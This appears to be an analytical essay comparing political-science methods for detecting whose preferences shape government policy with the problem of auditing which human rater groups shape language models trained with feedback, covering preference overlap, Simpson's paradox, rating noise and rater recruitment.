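The largest recent study, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), compares ten commercial models' answers to 47 questions from the European Social Survey with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and models from Mistral. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its most common answer was used for the comparison.

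The models' answers agreed more with those of people who were richer, better educated and less religious. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.039 higher with people who felt most comfortable about their household's income than with those who felt least comfortable, or about a fifth of a step on a five-point question. Agreement was 0.051 higher with Protestants than with Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, the religious groups with the lowest agreement. The widest difference was between countries, with agreement 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians. Giving every country the same mix of income, education and other traits barely changed the differences between countries.

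Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, the researchers compared the model with each person separately and then averaged the results. Averaging this way makes the result depend partly on how divided the group is, as Bartels describes for government policy. The average squared distance between a policy and a group's members equals the squared distance between the policy and the group's average, plus the variance within the group. A policy can therefore match a group's average exactly and still be far from what most members want. Similarly, a model with one fixed answer will tend to agree less with members of a divided group.

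Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, also favored the middle of the scale, which put their answers closer to those of people with moderate views. Wightman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain their main findings.

The pattern was broadly similar in models from American, French and Chinese companies. The companies might all have hired similar raters, or the models might have trained on much of the same text. The researchers suspect that the religious differences partly reflect questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, which most models either decline to answer or answer in support of equal rights. A model could have learned to respond this way from its raters, or the company could have written it into its rules.

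Outside Europe, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models agreed more with people in the United States, Canada and Chile than with people in Myanmar or Egypt. In the same study, using a country's own language brought models closer to its people's opinions in more than 82 percent of 240 cases. Agreement with a country can therefore rise without any change in the ratings used in training.

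Which group a model agrees with also depends on the questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians answer before elections and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. As in earlier research, agreement was generally highest with parties on the left and fell toward the right. Barmettler then showed leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and had them vote yes or no.

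On the referendums, most of the eight models that Barmettler analyzed agreed most with parties of the center and center-right. They agreed with the centrist party Die Mitte 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more. Replacing four possible answers with two may account for part of the change, but it would not explain why the order of the parties changed. The models and the raters behind them were the same in both tests.

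Grok 4.20 is an especially clear example of how agreement can arise without influence. It voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, at about the same rate for progressive and conservative ones. Its agreement with a party therefore depended mostly on how often that party had recommended a no vote, and a party that opposed every proposal would have agreed with it 94 percent of the time.

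## Overlapping preferences and tests limited to disagreement

Researchers can tell influence from coincidental representation only when groups want different things, and income groups in the United States seldom do. Enns reports that across Gilens's 1,779 proposed policies, support at the 90th income percentile correlates at 0.84 with support at the 10th and at 0.94 with support at the 50th. Political scientists have tried several ways around this overlap, and all of them have drawn serious objections. Anyone trying to infer from a model's answers which raters shaped it will face the same difficulty.

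### Several groups in one regression

Suppose the government follows only the affluent. Proposals that are popular with the affluent are usually popular with the poor too, so the chance of adoption will also rise with support among the poor. If support varies equally widely in both groups, a slope estimated for the poor alone will be

slope for the poor = effect of the poor + r × effect of the affluent

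where r is the correlation between the groups' preferences. If the poor have no effect, the affluent have an effect of 0.5 and r is 0.84, the slope for the poor is 0.42. Anyone who compared 0.42 with 0.5 would conclude that the government responds to both groups almost equally.

A regression that includes both groups avoids this error by comparing policies with equal support among the affluent but different support among the poor. But at a correlation of 0.94, affluent support predicts 88 percent of the variation in middle-class support, so only the other 12 percent can reveal a separate effect of the middle class. This makes the margin of error almost three times as wide as it would be if the groups' preferences were unrelated. Survey errors also make up a larger share of that 12 percent than of the total variation.

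In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate that 59 percent of regressions with several groups find that policy moves with the rich and against the poor, compared with only 8 percent of regressions that take each group separately. If regressions with several groups were simply better at detecting real influence, they argue, the choice of method should matter less in Europe, where lower-income citizens are thought to have more power. It matters just as much there, so they suspect a statistical problem. This evidence is only suggestive, since how much power lower-income Europeans have is part of what the research is trying to establish.

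The best-known regression of this kind comes from a 2014 article by Gilens and Page, which several news outlets reported as showing that the United States is an oligarchy. The regression included the middle class, the affluent and interest groups, with coefficients of 0.03 for the middle class and 0.76 for the affluent. An ordinary regression had produced implausible results, so Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors that affect different income groups alike. They attributed 17 percent of the overlap between the two groups' measured preferences to such errors, which lowered the estimated correlation from 0.94 to 0.78.

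Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tried the method on artificial data with the same correlation of 0.78. He set the true coefficient at 0.76 for the affluent and about 0.4 for the middle class. In more than 20 percent of runs, the method estimated the middle-class coefficient at 0.05 or less, which is essentially zero by Gilens and Page's standard. He also swapped the two published coefficients, giving the middle class 0.76 and the affluent 0.03, and the equation predicted almost as many of the real policy changes as before.

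Gilens replied that correlated preferences widen the margins of error but do not bias the estimates, and that his margins were narrow enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. He also found two faults in Bashir's simulation. Bashir had generated outcomes on a continuous scale and then converted them to yes or no, which shrank the middle class's true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. He had also discarded about 95 percent of the artificial datasets for not resembling the real one closely enough, and the estimated coefficient in the rest averaged only 0.11. When Gilens reran the simulation without either step, fewer than 1 percent of runs gave a result near zero.

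The reply answers Bashir's 20 percent figure fairly well, because the runs that Bashir kept were not typical of a world where the middle class has that much influence. But it doesn't show that the correction for shared survey errors was the right size. Enns finds that the results are highly sensitive to this correction, and he thinks Gilens and Page almost certainly made it too large. Nobody knows how much of the overlap comes from survey errors and how much from people of different incomes agreeing.

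### Counting who wins

Researchers can avoid regression by looking at policies on which majorities of two groups take opposite sides. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found only 185 such policies for the rich and the middle class in Gilens's data, about one in ten. The rich got their way on 98 of them (53 percent) and the middle class on 87 (47 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich got their way on 56 of the 101 policies where the two groups' support also differed by at least 10 percentage points.

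That looks nothing like domination by the affluent, but win rates only measure how often outcomes match a group's preferences. Most proposals fail, which raises the win rate of whichever group more often wants things to stay as they are.

| Majority support | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rich in favor (107 policies) | 40 | 67 |
| Only the middle class in favor (78 policies) | 20 | 58 |

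In 67 of its 87 wins, the middle class had opposed a proposal that failed. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted proposals at random, at the overall rate of 32 percent, the middle class would have won about 98 of the 185 disputes and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. So the rich did better than their 53 percent suggests. The government also adopted a larger share of the policies that only the rich favored (37 percent) than of those that only the middle class favored (26 percent), a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

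Some of the disputes are also not independent. Bashir points out that at least nine of the questions in Gilens's data concern the North American Free Trade Agreement, and that each counts as a separate victory for the wealthy even though Congress approved the agreement only once.

### Keeping only policies with a preference gap

Gilens's own remedy was to keep only the policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 points, even if majorities of both were on the same side. Removing the other policies can change the slopes in unexpected ways, although it seems natural to study influence where people disagree, and many researchers have copied the method.

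A reader's comment on *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, shows this with four imaginary policies. In one version, the government weighs the poor and the rich equally, so each policy's chance of adoption is the average of the two groups' support. In the other, it follows only the rich.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption, equal weight | Chance of adoption, rich only |
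|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When the government gives both groups equal weight, the slope across all four policies is 0.69 for each group. If a researcher keeps only the two disputed policies, each has a 50 percent chance of adoption, no matter how much either group supports it. The slope then drops to zero for both the poor and the rich, even though the government weighs both groups' preferences equally.

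When the government follows only the rich, the slope for the poor across all four policies is 0.38, only because the groups partly agree. On the two disputed policies, the slope is −1, as if the government were deliberately doing the opposite of what the poor want. This happens because support in one group falls by a point for each point it rises in the other, so a group's slope shows only its own weight minus the other group's.

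Real preferences are less opposed than those in the example. Even on the 723 policies where support among rich and poor differs by more than 10 points, the two groups' support has a correlation of 0.60. The example also treats the groups symmetrically, so giving them equal weight always produces equal slopes. It can't explain why Gilens found a slope near zero for the poor and a steep one for the rich.

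### Simpson's paradox

Enns attributes the difference to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a dataset disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Four more imaginary policies show how this can happen.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 25% |
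| D | 80% | 60% | 35% |

The affluent like policies A and B more than the poor do, and C and D less. From A to B, support rises by 40 points in both groups and the chance of adoption rises by 10 points, a slope of 0.25. The same happens from C to D. Yet across all four policies, the slope is zero for the poor and 0.4 for the affluent.

The reason is that A and B have better chances than C and D at any given level of support. The poor support A and B less than C and D, so combining the two pairs flattens the slope for the poor. The affluent support A and B more, so their slope becomes steeper.

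Gilens's data have the same structure. Proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did outnumbered those that the poor liked more, and they were more likely to pass at the same level of support. The 10-point filter makes the imbalance worse. If support for a policy is more than 10 points higher among the affluent than among the poor, it must be above 10 percent among the affluent and below 90 percent among the poor. The limits are reversed for policies that the poor like more.

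Enns first tested this explanation with simulations. He generated 1,000 artificial datasets that matched Gilens's in their averages, ranges and correlations, and gave the preferences of the poor and the affluent equal effects of 0.164. He also built in the higher chance of adoption for policies that the affluent liked more. When he applied Gilens's filter, the median slopes were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46.

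He then trimmed the real data so that the policies the affluent liked more and the policies they liked less had the same spread of support. After that, the slopes for the poor and the middle class were no longer near zero.

His last test kept all 723 policies and added a group intercept, a term that sets a separate baseline chance of adoption for policies the affluent like more than the poor do. The slopes became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

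The same problem affects studies of other groups. Two analyses of policies on which American men and women differed found that the government ignored women's preferences or even moved against them. That result disappeared when Enns applied the same corrections. When he applied the preference-gap method to political parties, it showed no responsiveness to Democrats or independents over more than two decades, which is hard to believe because Democrats often held power during that time.

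Enns shows that it would also be a mistake to conclude from 0.33 and 0.31 that rich and poor have equal influence. He simulated three kinds of government and analyzed each with the trimmed data that had corrected the paradox.

| Whose preferences affect policy in the simulation | Estimated slope for the poor | Estimated slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
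| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The corrected method gives nearly the same answer in all three cases. Because the groups' preferences remain correlated, the slope estimated for a group with no influence reflects the influence of the other group. Gilens's data therefore can't show whether the government ignores the poor or listens to them.

Regression works better for groups whose preferences overlap less. The general public's preferences have a correlation of only −0.07 with the positions of business interest groups, so Enns could estimate both effects in the same regression. The coefficients were 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, too close to distinguish statistically. This is good evidence that policy follows public opinion to some degree, but it doesn't show which members of the public have influence.

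### Whether the affluent still have an advantage

Including the group intercept makes the slopes equal, but the intercept itself is large. At the same level of affluent support, a policy had about twice the odds of adoption if the affluent liked it more than the poor did. Gelman asked Enns whether this wasn't close to what most people had thought Gilens meant.

Enns replied that Gilens's claims were about responsiveness, which the slope measures, and that an unequal intercept would be a different kind of advantage that nobody has explained. He finds it absurd to suppose that legislators track the difference between rich and poor opinion and act on it. He also doubts that the intercept is an advantage. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The proposal counts among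 the policies with better odds of passing because the affluent liked it more than the poor did, but most of the affluent did not want it to pass. In 1995, 81 percent of the affluent and 94 percent of the poor supported a proposal to help students who couldn't afford college. It counts among the policies with worse odds because the affluent liked it less than the poor did.

These examples show that the intercept can move policy away from what the affluent want, but a political advantage is a comparison between groups. More of the poor than of the affluent opposed cutting Medicare and refusing to help the students, so in both cases the intercept moves policy toward an outcome that suits the affluent better than it suits the poor. Branham and colleagues found a similar advantage for the rich even where majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed. Policies were about 10 percentage points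 more likely to pass if the rich supported them more strongly than the middle class did.

The affluent may not have caused this tilt. If the government followed only the affluent, two policies they supported equally would have the same odds of being adopted. In Gilens's data, the one that the poor liked less had twice the odds. Either the government was acting against the poor on purpose, or something else favored the policies that the poor liked less. The political scientist Robert Erikson has suggested the wider political environment, which could include interest groups, the very rich and politicians' own opinions. In that case the affluent would benefit from coincidental representation, getting policies they wanted because people whose preferences Gilens's surveys could not measure wanted them too.

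Including the intercept may also hide some of the groups' influence, because whether the affluent like a policy more than the poor do is itself a fact about their preferences. Policies A to D fit Enns's account perfectly, with equal slopes and a higher starting chance for A and B. They fit equally well with no group intercept and effects of 0.625 for the affluent and −0.375 for the poor. This is the extreme pattern that Elkjær and Klitgaard often found in regressions with several groups. The negative effect makes the second account less plausible, but the numbers don't rule it out.

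In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns found that even where the middle class and the wealthy differ, policy ends up about where it would if the government served only the middle class. The two groups mostly rank proposals in the same order, so following either group's preferences produces similar policies.

### How often raters disagree

Much less is known about how often majorities of different rater groups disagree than about how often majorities of different income groups do. Finding a group's majority preference requires many of its members to judge the same answers, and most preference datasets don't collect such judgments. In PRISM, each prompt has only one rater, so the dataset can show that Muslims and Buddhists tend to choose different kinds of answers, but not that they would disagree about the same pair of answers.

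*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer dataset, Community Alignment, with more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least 10 raters judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to compare majorities, but 10 raters is still very few. If 60 percent of people in each of two groups prefer the first answer, and five raters from each group judge the pair, the two majorities will disagree 43 percent of the time by chance. With about 60 raters from each group, they would still disagree about one time in ten.

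DICES comes closer to what is needed. It contains chatbot conversations, each with 123 human safety ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that the DICES raters agreed poorly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but that their demographic traits predicted their ratings only weakly. In another dataset, on toxic comments, agreement was about as low, at 0.27, yet traits such as age were strong predictors. Low agreement between individuals therefore doesn't show whether groups disagree. In DICES, much of the disagreement seems to be among people who share traits.

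People within a country also differ widely. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among answers written to express different values, for example traditional or secular ones. In every country, people's choices were on average fairly balanced, but substantial numbers leaned clearly toward each combination of values that the researchers studied. An average for American or Indian raters would describe many of the people behind it badly. (Raters don't always agree with themselves, either: *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave an identical answer scores 15 to 90 points apart.)

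Disagreement also depends on which answers raters see. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models write four answers to each prompt in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values. When they instead asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 percent. If all four answers are secular, religious and secular raters may well choose the same one and look alike in the data. Opinion polls probably overstate disagreement, because survey companies mostly ask about contentious issues. The share of policies or prompts on which groups disagree therefore depends partly on how the questions were chosen.

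### Auditing a model on contested prompts

Suppose an auditor knows what two rater groups prefer and wants to infer from a trained model's answers which group influenced it more. If the auditor follows Gilens and keeps only prompts on which the groups differ by more than 10 points, the result could be wrong for the same reason as in politics. With a model, it is easier to see where a group intercept might come from.

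After training on a reward, an answer's odds are its starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the raters. If the model already tended to give the answers that one group likes, those answers will stay more likely at any level of support. In this example, groups A and B have the same number of raters, both groups count equally in training, and k is 1.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
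| Group A's support for the first answer | 70% | 50% |
| Group B's support for the first answer | 50% | 70% |
| Overall support | 60% | 60% |
| Model's starting probability of giving it | 67% | 33% |
| Probability after training | 75% | 43% |

Both groups had equal influence on training, which multiplied the odds of the first answer by 1.5 on both prompts. The difference between the prompts was there before anyone rated an answer. But the auditor, who sees only the final probabilities, finds that the model gives the first answer more often when group A likes it more and less often when group B likes it more. This makes the model's answers seem to follow A's preferences and go against B's.

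An auditor with access to the starting model could compare its probabilities with the final ones and find the same change in the odds on both prompts. Political scientists cannot make this comparison for Congress, because they have no record of what it would have done before it heard from the public. A developer can also retrain the model without one group's comparisons, which avoids the need for regression.

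Even if the starting model has no lean, an audit that leaves out the prompts on which groups agree could find a slope of zero for both groups when both groups' ratings had shaped the model, as with the two disputed policies. Counting wins on contested prompts would not solve this. If a model usually refuses to take sides, the group that prefers cautious answers will win most disputes whether or not its ratings had any effect, just as the middle class won many disputes by wanting no change.

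A better audit would include prompts on which both groups favor the first answer, only A does, only B does, and neither does. With similar numbers of each and equally strong preferences, the groups' support would be uncorrelated, and a regression with both groups could separate their effects once it accounted for the starting model. An auditor can write new prompts to get this balance, whereas researchers who study governments are limited to policies that were actually proposed. Finding answers that divide the groups is difficult, but the more varied answers used in Community Alignment should help.

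### Two acceptable answers

Two groups may not be in conflict even when their majorities choose different answers, because a comparison forces each rater to reject one answer. If 55 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B choose the first answer, the majorities differ, but everyone might have been happy with either answer and had only a slight preference.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge three answers to each prompt separately as acceptable or not, instead of forcing them to choose between the answers. The participants were recruited in Malaysia from different ethnic groups and regions, and the prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, including religion, language and work. After filtering, the researchers had judgments from 20 people on 107 prompts, with three people judging the answers to each prompt.

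In 70 percent of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to a prompt. One of the paper's examples is the year Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Raters who had to choose one date might split even if most considered both reasonable.

Choosing a single winner for each prompt also made the three sets of answers look more unequal than they were. The first set won 57 prompts, the second 36 and the third 14. But at least two of the three participants accepted the first set's answer on 79 prompts, the second's on 80 and the third's on 73.

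The paper's main result is that 79 percent of prompts had two or more answers that at least two of the three people accepted. This is weak evidence of consensus because the threshold is easy to meet. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have qualified. When Chua and colleagues required all three people to accept an answer, only 21.5 percent of prompts had more than one. Some of the answers were also cautious in similar ways, which would make it easy to accept several of them.

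The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it has too few participants to show whether Malay and Chinese Malaysians, for example, find the same ones acceptable. Finding out would require asking raters from each group which answers are acceptable as well as which they prefer. Preference comparisons alone could look the same whether everyone accepts both answers or half of each group finds the first unacceptable and the other half finds the second unacceptable. Either answer will do in the first case, but in the second, a model that gives either one will fail half its users.

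## Noisy and unstable ratings

Raters also make choices they would not repeat. A person may misread an answer, click in a hurry or have no view, but the comparison still goes into the training data. Survey researchers have a similar problem, which may be one reason governments seem to ignore the poor.

### Error in measuring what the poor want

The political scientist James Stimson made this argument in a chapter of *Who Gets Represented?* (2011), edited by Enns and Wlezien. According to the review *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, he starts from the idea that people with higher incomes tend to know more about politics, so surveys probably measure their preferences with less error. Elkjær and Iversen's *The Political Representation of Economic Interests* (2020) supports the claim about knowledge. It reports that the chance of being highly informed about politics rises from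 19 percent in the lowest fifth of incomes to 35 percent in the highest.

Random error in measuring a group's support lowers the estimated slope. If a fifth of the variation in measured support is error, the slope will be a fifth too low, so a true effect of 0.5 will look like 0.4. The shortfall becomes much larger when two groups' preferences overlap and one regression includes both. In the table, the rich and the poor each have a true effect of 0.5. Surveys measure the support of the rich without error, but a fifth of the variation in the measured support of the poor is error.

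| Correlation between the groups' true preferences | Estimated slope for the poor | Estimated slope for the rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

When the rich and the poor mostly want the same things, an accurate measure of what the rich want also predicts fairly well what the poor want. The regression therefore attributes much of the poor's effect to the rich.

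Stimson's argument would explain why the rich look so much more influential in regressions with several groups than in separate regressions for each group. It would also explain why the gap is about the same for every kind of policy, since poorly informed people should be hard to survey on any subject. But it can't explain why negative slopes for the poor were very common in the review. If both groups had equal influence, random error would shrink the slope for the poor without making it negative on average.

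### Corrections that change the answer

Negative slopes can arise when two groups' answers contain the same errors. Suppose a question's wording makes everyone sound keener on a proposal than they are. A regression can remove part of that shared error by giving the poor a negative slope, which subtracts some of their measured support from the rich's. Gilens and Page suspected something similar, which is why they corrected for shared errors.

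Their remedy, which Bashir calls "rather non-standard", used 161 sets of survey questions. The questions in each set were about the same proposal and from the same year, but were worded differently. They compared how closely two income groups' answers correlated when both groups' answers were to the same version of a question and when they were to different versions. They attributed the whole difference to shared error and subtracted it.

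Enns gives three reasons why this subtracts too much. The versions often came from different surveys, which interviewed different people. Opinion can also change within a year, usually in the same direction for rich and poor. And a change in wording can change the policy being asked about. One question asked about making privacy violations a criminal offense, and another version asked about penalties that could put companies out of business. Support for the harsher version was 13 to 16 points lower in every income group, probably because fewer people wanted penalties that severe.

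Enns then reran Gilens's regression with 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. In 12 percent of them, the poor or the middle class had a clearly positive effect on policy. In another 44 percent, one of those groups had a clearly negative effect, which Gilens considers implausible. The combinations aren't equally likely, so 12 percent is not the probability that Gilens was wrong.

The type of correction matters even more than its size. Enns used Gilens's estimates of the errors to apply different corrections to the regression in Gilens and Page's 2014 article.

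| Correction | Slope for the middle class | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.93 | 1.66 |
| Errors that the groups share | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Random error in each group's answers | 0.98 | −0.18 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 |

Correcting for random error, as Stimson's argument would suggest, makes the middle class look influential and the affluent powerless. But this is poor evidence for Stimson's argument, because making both corrections gives absurd slopes. The slope for interest groups, whose positions overlap little with the public's, stayed between 0.45 and 0.55 under all three corrections.

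Standard corrections can fail even without this overlap. *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) shows that several widely used corrections are biased when researchers have to infer a trait they cannot observe directly. Sometimes the corrected estimate is worse than one that ignores the error.

### Groups that follow events more closely

In Elkjær and Iversen's simulation, only the rich seem to matter, and this result doesn't depend on survey error. All three income groups' answers contain the same amount of random variation. The rich want the government to spend 10 percent of national income, the middle class 30 percent and the poor 50 percent. The government spends 30 percent on average, but more in recessions and less in booms. All of the rich understand why, but 15 percent of the middle class and 25 percent of the poor think a government should budget like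 a household and cut back when money is short.

Over 200 periods, regressing changes in spending on changes in preferences gave a slope of 0.07 for the rich and about zero for the other two groups. This regression leaves out the average level of spending, which is the only sign that the government serves the middle class.

In the real data that Elkjær and Iversen analyzed, changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while levels of spending followed those of the middle class. These two results come from different survey questions. For changes, they compared two-year changes in social spending in 19 countries with how many people wanted more or less of it. For levels, they compared social spending in 21 democracies between 1985 and 2016 with the share of people who thought the government should reduce income differences. The slope for the middle class was 20, so a 10-point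 rise in its support for reducing income differences was associated with a rise in social spending of two percentage points of national income.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure information explains the first result. The second result has weaknesses too. The survey question changed along with the time horizon, and the result comes from a regression with three groups whose preferences are highly correlated. If surveys measured the middle class best, that group could dominate for the reason Stimson gave.

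Well-informed raters could mislead an auditor in the same way, because they tend to prefer correct answers. If automatic checks during training make a model more accurate, its answers will seem to reflect those raters' preferences even if the developer never used their comparisons.

### When noise changes the model

Noise in ratings is more serious than error in a survey about a government, because developers train the model on the ratings. Survey error affects what researchers conclude but doesn't change what the government did.

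Suppose two equally sized groups of raters, A and B, compare two answers to a prompt. Everyone in A prefers the first answer and picks it 90 percent of the time. Everyone in B prefers the second but picks it only 60 percent of the time, perhaps because they are working in a second language. The first answer then receives 90 percent of A's choices and 40 percent of B's, or 65 percent overall.

If the model started out evenly divided and k is 1, it will now give A's answer 65 percent of the time. If both groups had been equally reliable, it would have done so 50 percent of the time. Stronger optimization makes B's loss worse, and with k = 5 the model gives A's answer 96 percent of the time. Collecting more ratings from both groups wouldn't help, because the overall share of ratings favoring A's answer would stay at 65 percent.

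The removal test does not detect that B's ratings contain less information about what B wants than A's ratings contain about what A wants. Removing A's ratings would lower the model's chance of giving the first answer from 65 percent to 40 percent, and removing B's would raise it to 90 percent. Both changes are 25 points, so the two sets of ratings have equal influence.

The influence of a group's preferences can be measured by how much the model would change if only that group changed its mind and kept choosing as reliably as before. If A's members switched to the second answer, the model would drop from 65 to 25 percent. If B's members switched to the first, it would rise from 65 to 75 percent. A's preferences therefore have four times the influence of B's, and B would need four times as many raters to bring the model back to an even split.

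An auditor who measured agreement using the same ratings wouldn't find the problem either. The model gives A's answer 65 percent of the time, and A's raters chose it 90 percent of the time. It gives B's answer 35 percent of the time, and B's raters chose it 60 percent of the time. Agreement with the ratings is 0.75 for both groups, but agreement with what the members really want is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B.

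All this assumes that B's raters are making mistakes. As with the career prompt, a 60/40 split could also come from weak preferences or from a firmly divided group. Asking everyone twice would identify a firmly divided group, since its members would nearly always repeat their choice. Raters who each pick the second answer 60 percent of the time would repeat their choice only 52 percent of the time. But asking twice wouldn't distinguish weak preferences from carelessness.

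### Answers without a preference

Raters may also have no preference to record. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place people's ratings on a range from non-attitudes, which contain no information about values, to genuine preferences. In between are preferences that raters form on the spot, which depend on whatever the question brings to mind. The researchers also allow for plain mistakes, such as giving a decent score to a reply that only repeated the user's words.

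Researchers classified the 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had given the same answer very different scores. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four mistakes and one a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These labels are interpretations, and they depend heavily on the topic. The researchers judged every inconsistent rating of a routine exchange to be a non-attitude.

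In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. The dataset included three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other version of it.

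Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the less consistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores that were on average 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that amount, although the paper reports a shift of more than 13 points.

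The flips come from samples of five raters per request, a realistic number for training data. In one simulation, drawing only from the more consistent raters changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed 11. With so few raters, some close verdicts would probably change even if a developer dropped raters at random.

It is also unclear whether the less consistent raters were unreliable. For this analysis, the researchers did not repeat questions but measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to random sets of that person's scores. By this measure, someone who scores every self-harm request 90 can look more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones.

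If the lenient raters were clicking at random, their scores would average about 50 and hide their real opinions, and they would have lost influence, like group B. If they were instead drawing finer distinctions, a developer who screened them out would be removing a point of view. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether screening out such raters produces better reward models.

### Whether some groups are noisier

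Noise puts a group at a disadvantage only if its raters are noisier than others. If groups A and B were the same size, preferred different answers, and both picked their favorite 75 percent of the time, each answer would get half of the choices. The noise would make everyone's ratings less informative without favoring either group.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether traits such as race, sex, age, education, income, politics and the importance of religion predict inconsistency among 97 of the PluriHarms raters. None of the traits they tested had a statistically significant effect. The estimates for income and education, the traits closest to Stimson's argument, were almost zero. The largest estimate was for sex, with women's inconsistency scores 0.04 higher than men's. A score of 1 means that ratings varied as much as a random set of the same person's ratings. Of the variation in scores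 that traits didn't explain, the theme of the request accounted for about half and lasting differences between raters for about 11 percent. The researchers report that traits also predicted little in PRISM.

This is evidence against directly applying Stimson's argument about voters to raters. Richer people may know more about fiscal policy, but that gives them no obvious advantage in judging whether a request is harmful. Noise in the ratings seems unlikely to differ much between men and women or between rich and poor, at least on this task.

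Small differences remain possible, as the researchers acknowledge, and 97 people are too few to say much about minorities. The PluriHarms analysis also left out country and fluency in English, which seem more likely than income to affect how reliably someone compares two long answers. The measure also can't detect a group that consistently understands the task differently, for example if one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

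Noise may be more common among people who share an opinion, even if no demographic group is noisier than another. In PluriHarms, raters who saw less harm in the requests were much less consistent, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score. Traits such as age and income would not identify this group of lenient raters.

Repeating some questions would show which groups of raters are noisier. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that showing raters 5 percent of their items a second time would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency, but comparing large groups would take fewer repeats per rater.

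## Who rates and how much each rater contributes

Even careful and consistent raters have no influence on a model if the developer never hires them. Developers choose where to recruit, which languages to work in, how to test applicants and how to pay. The people they hire then do very different amounts of work. Any of these choices, or the differences in workload, can change a group's share of the comparisons before training begins.

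### Recruitment

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. These figures are rough because each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. English made up at least 96 percent of the data.

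Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team that would recognize what different groups find offensive, but for legal reasons they couldn't hire people by demographic traits. Instead, they asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging what was offensive, and considered the answers when hiring. A team hired this way can include raters who know how a group feels but no one who belongs to it.

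In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) wrote that a model's raters should include members of the groups it will affect. The 21 raters who answered their survey came from a range of backgrounds but tended to be White and American.

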